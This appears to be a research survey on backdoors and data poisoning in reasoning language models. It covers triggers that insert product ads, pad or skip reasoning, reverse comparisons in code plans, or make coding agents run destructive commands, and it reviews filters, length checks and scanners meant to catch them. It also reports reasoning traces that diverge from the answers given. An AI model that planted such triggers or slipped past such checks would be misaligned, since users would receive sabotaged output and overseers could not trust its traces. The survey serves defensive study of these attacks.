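### Why the answers changed this time

Chaudhari and colleagues put the earlier attack's success rate at 5% to 15% and link it to keeping the training answers clean, a requirement their own attack also meets. The important difference between the attacks is which questions have clean answers. Foerster and colleagues trained their model on correct answers to the factorial questions that were meant to trigger the attack. The NordVPN dataset contains no privacy questions, so no example teaches the model to leave the product out of its privacy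 advice.

This fits the view that clean answers teach a model to ignore its trace. If that view is right, the poisoned model should sometimes mention NordVPN in its trace but not in its answer when asked a chemistry problem like the carriers. Chaudhari and colleagues score only responses, so their results can't confirm this or show how many altered traces failed to affect the answer.

The attacks also differ in that a recommendation can appear alongside a correct answer, while the Lucas product has to replace one. The results for online privacy give some idea of how much this matters. With chemistry carriers in both cases, the advertisement succeeded 69.0% of the time and the false claim about anonymity 22.0%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false concept has to compete with correct information from the model's original training. The false links between number problems had to compete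 with both that information and the clean answers.

It is less clear that a pattern of reasoning moved from chemistry to privacy, as the name of the attack implies. The dataset contains no privacy questions or answers, but the altered traces contain reasoning about privacy. In the pasted version, the trace even includes a restatement of a user's concern about medical privacy, followed by advice. A model trained on such text could learn to associate privacy with NordVPN much as it would from a web page. Putting the same sentences into ordinary training text would test whether the reasoning format matters, but *Thought-Transfer* doesn't include that comparison. The attack is a threat in either case, because traces are long and few people read them closely.

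### Filtering the traces

A developer could try to remove the poisoned examples before training. Foerster and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 read the question, trace and answer of 210 examples from each set and flag logical inconsistencies. It flagged 43.9% of the clean examples, because clean training data is full of false starts and detours. It flagged 98.6% of the poisoned examples in the set of number problems, but only 63.8% in the set on intervals and 66.8% in the set on sequences. Sorting the flagged examples by type of error helped little, because a defender would need to know which errors the attacker had planted.

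They conclude that filtering is impractical, which seems too pessimistic for the number problems. If a developer deleted every flagged example, about 3 of the 210 poisoned ones would remain, and even 30 had no effect in the main experiment. The developer would also lose nearly half of the clean data, but might accept that with a large dataset. Their conclusion is better supported for the interval problems, where filtering would leave about 76 poisoned examples and 561 clean ones, so 12% of the remaining data would still be poisoned.

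The time these checks take is a weaker objection. Each took about 45 seconds, so checking a dataset of 114,000 traces would take roughly 1,400 hours, or less than a day with a hundred checks running at once. A developer could instead compare the model's reasoning with its answers at run time, as Chain-of-Scrutiny does, but would then have to run the check on every question.

Blended traces are harder to filter because they solve the right problem and their solutions contain no false steps. Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace's consistency, telling it to overlook reasonable detours and penalize irrelevant ones. In the harder case, where carriers and target both came from chemistry, a cutoff that removed 14% of clean traces caught 41% of the pasted ones but only 18% of the blended ones. On the s1 data, that cutoff would discard about 139 clean traces to remove two of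 the ten altered ones. Filtering by perplexity did worse than chance, removing 18% of clean traces and 15% of poisoned ones.

A better judge may not be enough. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that a single model judges long traces poorly and proposes a consensus of several models, but its method looks for defective steps, and a blended trace may have none. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies poisoning outside reasoning traces, tests a judge given a full description of the attack and concludes that poisoned data can survive this kind of filter.

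Both groups examined traces one at a time, but the attack depends on repetition across many traces. A developer could search the whole dataset for rare names that recur where the question doesn't require them. An invented textbook in ten chemistry traces, or an unfamiliar library in two hundred programming traces, should stand out even to someone who doesn't know what the attacker wants. Chaudhari and colleagues did not try this search, and it would help little against the false claim about aromaticity, which introduces no new name.

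## Backdoors that lengthen or skip the reasoning

BadChain, DarkMind, ShadowCoT and the two poisoning studies change the content of a model's reasoning, but other backdoors change its length. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reason at much greater length when a trigger appears and still give the right answer. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained them to answer without reasoning when a trigger appears. Extra reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting, while skipping it mainly reduces accuracy.

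### BadThink: filler before the solution

A clean training example in BadThink, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, is a question x with a sound reasoning trace r and a correct answer y. To poison it, Liu and colleagues attach a trigger t to the question and put a long passage R in front of the trace:

(x ⊕ t, R ⊕ r, y)

The trigger is an oddly worded request to check the reasoning. The passage discusses mathematical problems in general, such as how to identify their structure, without solving the one in the question. A triggered model asked about the four pens and the notebook would write pages of such discussion before reaching 12 + 5 = 17 dollars.

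The stated goal is to maximize the average, over all questions, of

1(same answer) × (length of triggered trace / length of untriggered trace)

where the first factor is 1 if the answer matches the original model's and 0 if it doesn't. A trace fifty times as long counts for nothing if the answer changes. But the training never calculates this product. Liu and colleagues optimize only the filler passage: GPT-4o writes candidates and scores them for fluency and for resemblance to real traces, and the best ones guide the next round. The victim model then learns to imitate the poisoned examples.

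The experiments covered six open models on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GSM8K. An attack counted as successful if the triggered reasoning trace was more than twice as long as the clean one. The success rate was 100% in 23 of the 24 main tests. The table gives the increase in length and the change in accuracy for the shorter of two filler passages.

| Model | MATH-500: length, accuracy change | GSM8K: length, accuracy change |
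|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | ×9.7, −21.4% | ×33.7, −44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | ×9.5, −14.3% | ×40.0, −26.7% |
| OpenR1 7B | ×8.6, 0% | ×30.0, 0% |
| Light-R1 7B | ×12.4, −13.3% | ×35.9, −40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | ×7.1, +5.0% | ×34.1, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | ×9.4, 0% | ×34.6, 0% |

Negative numbers in the accuracy column must be losses, although the paper's formula would make them improvements. With the longer passage, Light-R1's figure on GSM8K is −85.7%. A model that already solves most school problems has no room to gain 86 points, but the figure matches a drop from 14 correct answers to 2. So the two largest models usually still reach the correct answer, but the smaller ones often no longer do, and an operator who checked answers would notice.

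Each test also has only 15 questions. If the trigger caused an error in one answer in ten, such a test would still show no change about a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues also removed outliers and degenerate traces after the runs, which could have hidden some failures.

### BadReasoner: a trigger with degrees

In BadReasoner, the attacker controls the amount of extra reasoning by repeating a trigger word. To make the poisoned training examples, Yi and colleagues had another language model add redundant checks to a correct reasoning trace, one for each copy of the trigger added to the question. Clean examples pair the question with its normal trace, and the answer is the same in both kinds of example. On one question in the paper, about a 360-piece puzzle, the model uses 117 tokens without the trigger, 289 with one copy and 368 with two, and correctly answers 1 hour each time.

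The objective is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the mixed data:

θ* = arg min L(θ; D_clean ∪ D_poison)

Minimizing L makes the training responses more probable, but the formula has no term for length. The model learns the rule by contrasting examples that contain no trigger, one copy of it, or two copies. Twenty poisoned examples for each number of copies were enough to teach the model this rule.

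Yi and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and CoT-Flan, a mixed set of commonsense and logic questions. With one copy of the trigger, outputs were 2.2 to 4.4 times as long as those of the same models fine-tuned on clean data. With two copies, they were 2.9 to 5.8 times as long. The number of copies controls output length less exactly than the paper suggests. For DeepSeek-R1 7B on MATH-500, the first copy added 450 tokens and the second only 155. But outputs kept getting longer with four copies, although the training examples in that test had at most three.

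The trigger usually raised accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 7B solved 45% of the MATH-500 problems without the trigger and 64% with two copies of it, and Yi and colleagues suggest that the extra checks helped. However, Zhu and colleagues measured 92.8% for the same model before any tampering. The 45% score is probably so low because fine-tuning taught the model to reason too briefly, as most of the traces in Yi and colleagues' datasets are under 500 tokens long.

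Even the triggered traces are short for a reasoning model, averaging 458 tokens on GSM8K with two copies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, recorded 921 tokens for an unmodified DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size on 50 problems from the same benchmark. What Yi and colleagues call overthinking may therefore be a partial return to normal length. Their experiment shows that a trigger can set the length of a trace, but not that it can make a model that already reasons at normal length think too long.

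### What a longer trace costs

Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model normally generates 300 tokens for the problem about the pens and the notebook. With BadThink's factor of 34.6, it would generate about 10,400. Liu and colleagues report that a 300-token response took 5 to 10 seconds on their four processors, or 30 to 60 tokens a second. At that speed, the triggered response would take three to six minutes, which agrees with the three to five minutes they measured. They put the triggered response's energy use at 0.13 kilowatt-hours, compared with 0.005 for the clean response.

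At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, the cost of the answer rises from 0.3 cents to about 10 cents. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, give a price of 270 dollars per million for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, which would raise the cost of the same answer from 8 cents to 2.80 dollars. A customer who can't see the reasoning may get the same short answer with a larger bill. If users pay a flat fee, the company running the application pays the extra cost.

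BadReasoner's effect on a single question is much smaller. It increases the output from 135 to 458 tokens, which adds 5 to 11 seconds at the same speed. A million triggered questions would add 323 million tokens, which would cost about 3,200 dollars at the lower price.

### Slowdown without a backdoor

A hostile input can also slow down a model that nobody has tampered with. Kumar and colleagues hid decoy problems in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a user. The model worked on the decoy, then answered the user's question correctly. Its reasoning grew 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another. Deleting the decoy removes the cause of this slowdown, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights and needs only a short trigger. An operator could tell the two apart by running the slow input on a trusted copy of the model. If that copy is also slow,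 the input is the cause.

Liu and colleagues compared BadThink, a backdoor, with OverThink on a 14-billion-parameter model. BadThink made the reasoning more than twice its normal length in 94% of runs, and OverThink did so in 20%. However, BadThink requires the attacker to retrain the model, while Kumar and colleagues assume that an attacker using OverThink has no access to the weights.

The comparison is also a problem for BadReasoner, whose attacker sends triggered questions directly to the victim's service. Anyone who can do that could send a hard puzzle instead, without poisoning anything. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, three early reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, about twice as many as a triggered BadThink response. A planted trigger is more useful when it reaches the model through other people's requests. Liu and colleagues describe a popular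 plug-in whose prompt templates contain the trigger, so every customer who uses it sets off the backdoor.

### BoT: an answer without a thought

BoT, short for "Break CoT", removes the reasoning instead of padding it. A clean example pairs a question with a full trace and an answer. In a poisoned example, the question has a trigger and the response is the answer alone. Zhu and colleagues used 200 of each and trained the models in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs. The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l):

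L = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before training, β is a scale factor, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For clean questions, the preferred response contains reasoning and the rejected one doesn't. Zhu and colleagues swapped the two for triggered questions.

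The experiments covered DeepSeek-R1 at three sizes, Marco-o1 and QwQ. An attack counted as successful if the model left its thought block empty, and success rates ranged from 92.9% to 100%. "Clean accuracy" here means the share of untriggered questions on which the model still reasoned, rather than the share it answered correctly, and it was at least 96.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 7B's average output fell from 1,487 tokens to 18 when the trigger was present.

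The next table shows the share of problems solved after ordinary fine-tuning, first without the trigger and then with it. MGSM contains grade-school math problems, AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming tasks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Marco-o1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (English) | 94.0%, 15.2% | 80.4%, 28.8% | 94.4%, 39.2% |
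| MATH-500 | 93.0%, 25.0% | 89.0%, 23.8% | 87.0%, 35.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3%, 16.7% | 16.7%, 10.0% | 33.3%, 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.1%, 12.5% | 23.2%, 7.1% | 37.5%, 14.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that skipping the reasoning reduces accuracy more on harder problems. When they sorted mathematics problems by difficulty, DeepSeek-R1 7B lost 3.2% of its accuracy on the basic ones and 82.7% on the expert ones. But the paper's benchmark results don't fit that pattern, because the same model lost 84% of its accuracy on grade-school problems, more than on any harder benchmark. The "basic" group may contain only single-step problems, but the paper doesn't define the group.

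An empty thought block also doesn't prove that the model did no reasoning. After preference training, DeepSeek-R1 14B left the block empty on 99.8% of questions containing the trigger but still wrote an average of 641 tokens. Some of that text was probably reasoning that had moved into the answer.

As with overthinking, an attacker can make a model skip its reasoning without a backdoor. A plain request to answer without thinking never emptied the thought block in DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ. But in the talk *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu (2025), one of BoT's creators, shows that adding an empty thought block to the end of the prompt makes an unmodified model skip its reasoning. That method requires control over the prompt's format, while the backdoor needs only an ordinary-looking question at the end of the user's message.

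### Checking the length

Checking a model's answers can catch BoT, because many of the answers are wrong. The check misses a backdoor that makes the model overthink but still answer correctly, though it catches one that keeps the model from finishing. In Zhang and colleagues' Deadlock Attack, a planted trigger makes words such as "wait" more likely after each sentence, so the model continues until it reaches its token limit. In a preliminary test, before they planted the trigger, the method lengthened responses from 921 tokens to the 4,000-token limit and increased response time from 26 to 103 seconds.

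A defender could instead count tokens, but Liu, Yi, Zhu and their colleagues did not test this as a defense. For BoT it would take almost no extra work, because the check used to measure the attack's success also detects it. Flagging every empty thought block would catch 97.7% of triggered responses from the fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 7B, with false alarms on at most 2.6% of clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tested three other defenses. A filter for odd words found only 7% of their natural-sounding triggers, a scanner for backdoored models rarely worked, and further training on 50 clean examples left the backdoor in place. As Hu and colleagues note, looking for false steps doesn't help when there is no reasoning to inspect. A missing trace is easy to notice, but checking for one would work less well on models that are free to skip thinking on easy questions.

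For BadThink, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on six stylistic features, such as vocabulary and punctuation. It labeled 66.7% of traces correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as evidence of stealth, but total length is not one of the six features. On GSM8K, triggered traces are at least 30 times as long as clean ones, so a crude length limit should catch nearly all the triggered traces.

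BadReasoner is harder to catch with a token limit. DeepSeek-R1 7B averaged 217 tokens on triggered CoT-Flan questions and 254 on untriggered MATH-500 problems, so no single limit can separate triggered from untriggered outputs. The operator needs an estimate of how long each question should take. Yi and colleagues tested two other defenses. Telling the model to be concise shortened its triggered GSM8K outputs only from 458 tokens to 386, and further training on 100 clean examples didn't remove the effect.

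One way to estimate a response's normal length is to sample several responses to the same question. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a study of ordinary overthinking, compares such samples to find unusually long ones. This would fail against a backdoor because the question contains the trigger, so every sample would be long. The baseline has to come from a trusted model or from similar questions. Long traces are also common without an attack. In the same study, accuracy fell sharply as traces grew longer, and wrong traces contained more self-contradiction than correct ones of similar length.

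A hard cap on tokens limits the cost of padded reasoning, but it could cut the model off before it starts on the problem if the filler comes first, as it does in BadThink. A cap would do less harm with BadReasoner, which adds its extra checks after a complete solution. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes using the model's attention patterns to tell useful reflection from runaway repetition, which could allow a system to intervene without cutting off sound work.

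Operators can also look for a length backdoor before they deploy a model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, planted one in models that summarize documents, then searched for phrases z that lengthen the summary. Simply maximizing the extra length ΔL(z) flagged 66 of 80 clean models, because words such as "detailed" lengthen any model's output. They therefore subtracted a penalty:

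J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ · C(z)

C(z) measures how similar the phrase's effect on the model's internal state is in direction to that of an explicit request for a long summary, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A phrase scores well only if it lengthens the output without closely matching the internal effect of such a request. The corrected search flagged 13 of the 80 clean models and at least 80% of the poisoned ones. Li and colleagues then used the recovered phrases to train the backdoor out, and summaries produced with the trigger present returned to nearly normal length.

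Nobody appears to have tried this search on reasoning traces, where it would take far more compute. The search generates responses for each of about 41,000 candidate tokens before it begins to combine them into phrases. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a three-token trigger, the whole procedure would take roughly 50 to 75 hours on one processor, even when the responses are summaries of at most a few hundred tokens.

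## Code-writing models: SABER, GUARD and AKRASIA

A false step can do more damage in programming than in arithmetic, because someone may run the resulting program many times on other people's data. The error can be as small as changing "greater than" to "less than", which leaves a program that still runs but does the opposite of what the user asked. DarkMind's random-number flaw required replacing only one function. But programmers can check code by testing it, without reading the model's reasoning.

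In some coding systems, a planning model writes the chain of thought, or plan, and a code model turns the plan into a program. An attacker who can't tamper with the code model can try to steer it through the plan.

### SABER: a poisoned plan

*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind. The attacker alters some of a planning model's training examples, trains the model on them and uploads it to a public hub. When the trigger appears in a request, the model reverses a comparison in its plan.

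Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. A correct plan keeps a running result and replaces it whenever the next number is greater, but the poisoned plan replaces it whenever the next number is less. Given the list 3, 9, 4, the program returns 3 instead of 9, without an error message.

The trigger is ordinary emphasis formatting on one word of the request. Jin and colleagues used an older code model to find the word most closely associated with the operator they planned to reverse. Users often emphasize words themselves, so they could supply the trigger without the attacker's involvement, but only if they emphasized the right word. In one printed example, emphasis on three other words in the same request left the plan correct.

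The planning model's training set had 9,000 examples, of which only 754 contained a suitable operator. At the highest poisoning rate, the researchers reversed the comparison in 540 of these, which is 6% of the whole set but 72% of the suitable examples.

SABER was tested on requests from HumanEval and OpenEval, two sets of Python problems, and an attack counted as a success when the plan matched the poisoned target. The success rates were 80.95% and 72.73%, which correspond to 17 of 21 requests and 16 of 22. The paper's human study also used 21 and 22 samples. An older attack that inserts a nonsense word at several points in the request succeeded on only one fewer request in each set. With 360 poisoned examples instead of 540, the older attack did better than SABER. The claim that SABER is the most effective of these attacks therefore has little support.

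The evidence on detection is also thin. Three graduate students caught SABER's examples in 3.17% of their judgments, compared with 85.71% and 100% for two attacks that use nonsense words. But each set of samples showed the same request with all three attacks, and a nonsense word is bound to attract more attention than an emphasized one. The paper mentions no clean samples in the test, so the students' false-alarm rate is unknown.

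### Does the program follow the plan?

A false plan does harm only if the code model follows it, and code models often seem not to. Jin and colleagues gave plans from the poisoned model to eight DeepSeek and Qwen code models. Each solved two to six fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems than it did with plans from a clean model. If the triggers were present, as the description implies, about 17 of the plans contained a reversed comparison. Jin and colleagues present the small loss as a sign of stealth, but it also suggests that the code models left many of the reversed comparisons out of their programs.

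The code model receives both the request and the plan, which conflict when the user asks for the largest number and the plan keeps the smallest. A capable code model can follow the request rather than the plan, much as the reasoning models tested by Phan and colleagues recovered from a false sum. SABER's success rate measures corrupted plans, so the rate of corrupted programs is probably much lower.

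### GUARD: judging and rewriting the plans

*GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a defense proposed by several of the same researchers, uses two agents to clean a planning model's training data before training. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, reads each request and plan, checks whether the plan solves the problem, and looks for odd formatting or other possible triggers. If it flags the example, the repair agent, GPT-3.5, writes a new plan based on three similar problems that the judge did not flag.

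GUARD appears to rewrite only the plan in a flagged example and leave the request unchanged. If so, a repaired example pairs the trigger with a sound plan, which should teach the model to ignore the emphasis. False alarms also do less harm when flagged examples are rewritten rather than deleted. Deleting every flagged example would have removed nearly half of Foerster and colleagues' clean data.

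The table gives the number of successful attacks with 540 poisoned examples. ONION deletes words that make a request less predictable. Paraphrasing has another model reword the request, and BKI removes training examples with suspicious keywords.

| Test requests | No defense | ONION | Paraphrasing | BKI | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (21) | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| OpenEval (22) | 16 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

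GUARD cut the success rate from 80.95% to 19.05% on HumanEval and from 72.73% to 36.36% on OpenEval. It was the best of these defenses, though on OpenEval it beat BKI by only one request. Jin and colleagues don't report how many poisoned examples the judge caught. With 90 poisoned examples, SABER had success rates of 14.29% on HumanEval and 4.55% on OpenEval. The rates after GUARD are higher, which suggests that at least 90 poisoned examples got past it.

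GUARD reduced the quality of the plans only slightly. BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a plan's wording matches a reference plan, fell from 46.33 to 44.41 on HumanEval and from 49.08 to 45.96 on OpenEval. Paraphrasing cut it to 37.60 and 31.12. In eight comparisons, code models solved zero to two more problems with GUARD's plans than with the poisoned ones. The researchers conclude that GUARD improves code generation, but one or two extra problems out of about twenty could easily be chance, so the results show only that the defense did no obvious harm.

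GUARD's main weakness is that the defender must have the training data. SABER's attacker uploads a finished model, so a user who downloads it has no training examples to clean. That user could paraphrase requests or, more simply, test the programs the model writes, since a function that returns the smallest number instead of the largest fails almost any test.

### AKRASIA: current models and a tampered prompt

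The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote short plans. In *AKRASIA* (September 2026), Chua, Nambiar and colleagues attacked six much more capable models that reason at length. Prompt attacks designed for code are still rare, so *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) had to adapt BadChain and DarkMind from language tasks for comparison.

Like BadChain, AKRASIA does not change the model's weights and requires control of the user's prompt. The attacker adds one worked example with the trigger, one without it, and a written description of the hidden rule. The trigger is a piece of code that the attacker inserts in the user's question, such as a comment or a statement that does nothing. The planted behavior ranges from wasting time or memory to installing a malicious package.

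The next table gives attack success rates averaged over trigger types. For code generation, the second figure appears to be how often the planted behavior occurred without the trigger. The last four columns are for multiple-choice questions about code, where the attacker wants the model to choose a particular wrong option. PeerGuard has models check one another's reasoning, and Chain-of-Scrutiny compares a model's reasoning with its answer.

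| Model | Code generation: with trigger, without | Multiple choice, no defense | Chain-of-Scrutiny | ONION | PeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4%, 5.2% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 61.6% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.7%, 20.6% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 80.3%, 11.3% | 87.1% | 98.5% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7%, 7.3% | 92.0% | 9.4% | 55.4% | 72.3% |
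| GPT-5.5 | 55.2%, 34.5% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | not reported | 86.2% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.3% |

The widely quoted rate of 99.34% comes from the multiple-choice questions. The highest rate for writing malicious code, a more serious outcome, was 90.4%. GPT-5.5 also produced the planted behavior in about a third of cases without the trigger, so the attack worked poorly as a backdoor for that model. With the trigger, accuracy on code generation fell from 94.6% to 80.8% for GPT-5.5 and from 95.4% to 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Chua and colleagues say that the attack has little to no effect on accuracy, which is true of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek but not of these two models.

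They also report that AKRASIA remained effective in 14 of 18 combinations of model and defense. Three of the four exceptions involve GPT-5.5, where this version of the attack had already failed without a defense and two of the defenses raised its success rate. The only defense that clearly worked was Chain-of-Scrutiny on Claude Sonnet 5, but it made the attack more successful on Qwen, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some versions of the attack are also designed to keep the trigger out of the written reasoning, and two developers who reviewed a small sample of outputs found those versions harder to spot.

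The objection to BadChain's threat model is even stronger here, because the attacker already states the rule in plain words and could just ask for the malicious code. The study shows that several leading models will follow such an instruction, but not that the worked examples or the trigger add much. A provider could also screen the prompt for instructions to add unrelated code, but none of the three defenses does this.

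### Agents that run their own commands

A planted flaw does more damage when no person checks the model's actions, and a coding agent often reads files, runs commands and acts on the results without asking. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3.5 models to issue a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's work, when a trigger appears in a file or other tool result. Because the agent can find the trigger while it works, the attacker doesn't need to control the user's prompt.

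The attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on unfamiliar code repositories, but only with a high proportion of poisoned sessions. The researchers tested one planted command at several poisoning rates, and it never succeeded on those repositories until there was at least one poisoned session for every four clean ones.

In the poisoned sessions, the model's reasoning trace acknowledges the trigger before the harmful command. When Syros and colleagues removed these acknowledgments from the training data, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the larger one. The larger model still carried out the attack in 60.9% of trials on tasks like those in its training. At least in this design, the reasoning that makes the backdoor work in new settings would also reveal it to anyone who reads the trace.

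Further training on ordinary coding tasks left the backdoor in place and restored most of the smaller model's lost ability. On one benchmark it raised the score to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. The researchers argue that such gains would encourage people to adopt the model. However, the original model had no equivalent extra training, so an honest competitor could offer the same improvement. The larger model recovered less. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% after poisoning and was 47.3% after the extra training.

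### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

All of these are laboratory attacks. The closest thing to an observation from a model in public use is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant description of the customer. With no description, 19% of the programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

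CrowdStrike ran each task five times, so 27.2% is 68 of 250 programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. A gap that large would be unusual by chance in a single comparison, but the company tried 121 descriptions and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Chance is a less likely explanation because the effect clusters on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Another language model graded the code, and its grades matched a human grader's about 91% of the time.

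Ordinary business context doesn't seem to have a similar effect. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral requests with versions set in industries such as energy and defense. Automated tools flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. None of the settings was political, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the DeepSeek result. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts in the study.

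The reasoning traces that CrowdStrike quotes come from refusals, not from the insecure programs, so they don't show why those programs were less secure. No published trace shows the model deciding to weaken its code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong. In the traces of some refusals, the model noted that the group was sensitive and that helping might be against policies, then decided to "focus on the technical aspects" and wrote a detailed plan. But its answer was a one-line refusal, so here too the answer departed from the trace.

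A planted backdoor is a poor explanation for these results. The backdoors in this section usually make a rare or absent behavior occur most of the time, whereas the political terms raised an existing flaw rate by about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike found no poisoned data and no sign that anyone wanted this outcome, and says deliberate training for insecure code "seems unlikely". It suggests a plausible but untested explanation, that training the model to follow Chinese content rules gave certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work.

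DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so researchers could look for a backdoor more directly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that researchers can use without knowing the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, and the scanner tries to extract them. It also looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output that occur when a trigger is present. Recovering poisoned examples from DeepSeek-R1 would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a higher rate of flaws.

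### Has anyone found one in use?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberately planted reasoning backdoor in a deployed system. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) looked for cases of governments supplying AI companies with ready-made backdoors and found "no public evidence" of any. Kaplan was writing for a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and so had a strong incentive to publicize a real case.

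The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, because faulty code produced by a backdoor looks like an ordinary bug. Security researchers still treat the risk as practical. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) discusses how an attacker can use poisoned datasets and models to run code on the computer of someone who uses a coding agent. The command leaves a record on the machine, which investigators could find even if nobody had read the model's reasoning.

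## Backdoors in models that reason without words

Every attack described so far leaves a defender some text to examine, even if it is only an empty thought block. Some experimental models use continuous latent reasoning, which means they pass vectors (lists of numbers) from one step to the next and produce words only for the answer. DarkMind's latent triggers are different because they appear in written reasoning. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) planted a backdoor in continuous latent reasoning models that makes them produce the attacker's chosen answer almost every time. The attack works on small models, but there is only weak evidence that it corrupts the hidden reasoning and not just the answer.

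### The Coconut design

Parekh's experiments start from Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a design that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. At each position t, an ordinary language model computes a final vector h_t. It uses h_t to score every possible next token, picks one, and looks up that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. While Coconut is reasoning, it skips the choice of a token and feeds h_t straight back in. After a prompt of i tokens, the inputs are

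e(x₁), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, …, h_{t−1}

where e(x) is the embedding of token x. Given the question about the pens and the notebook, the model would never write 4 × 3 = 12. It would compute a fixed number of vectors and then write 17.

The training begins with ordinary written chains. At stage k, latent vectors replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the text that remains. Hao and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their tests included ProntoQA, which asks whether a statement follows from given rules, and ProsQA, which asks the model to find a path through a web of such rules.

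| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Latent vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages without the vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written word commits the model to one. But the third row shows that the staged training accounts for nearly all of the gain on the two logic tests, and the vectors make a clear difference only in arithmetic.

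### A trigger in the embedding table

Parekh's attack, ThoughtSteer, assumes an attacker who trains a model and publishes it. The trigger is a short string in the user's question. During training, a learned vector φ takes the place of the trigger's normal embedding e_t, and the attacker adjusts φ and the model's weights together to minimize

L = λ_c · L_clean + λ_p · L_poison(φ) + λ_r · ‖φ − e_t‖²

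The first term keeps the answers to clean questions correct, the second teaches the attacker's answers when φ is present, and the third keeps φ close to the original embedding. The λs set the weight of each term. Afterwards, the attacker writes φ into the trigger's row of the embedding table. Unlike a model backdoored with ShadowCoT, the finished model needs no software beyond what latent reasoning already requires.

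The model computes its first latent vector from a question that contains φ, so that vector differs from the one it would compute without φ. The model then uses that vector to compute the second, and so on for three steps in Coconut and six in SimCoT, the other design Parekh attacked. According to Parekh, the change grows at each step until the model reaches the wrong answer.

On ProntoQA, the target is the opposite of the correct answer, and on ProsQA it is a wrong option. On GSM8K, the target is −(a + 7919), where a is the correct answer, so the pens and the notebook would cost −7,936 dollars. Parekh says that these targets overlap with natural answers, but answers to school word problems are rarely large negative numbers, and any customer would notice one. As in BadChain, the model has to find the correct answer, 17, to produce the wrong one.

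### Results and further training

Parekh counts a success when the model answers a question correctly without the trigger but gives the attacker's answer with it. This excludes ordinary errors, which inflate the success rates of several earlier attacks.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before the attack | Clean accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
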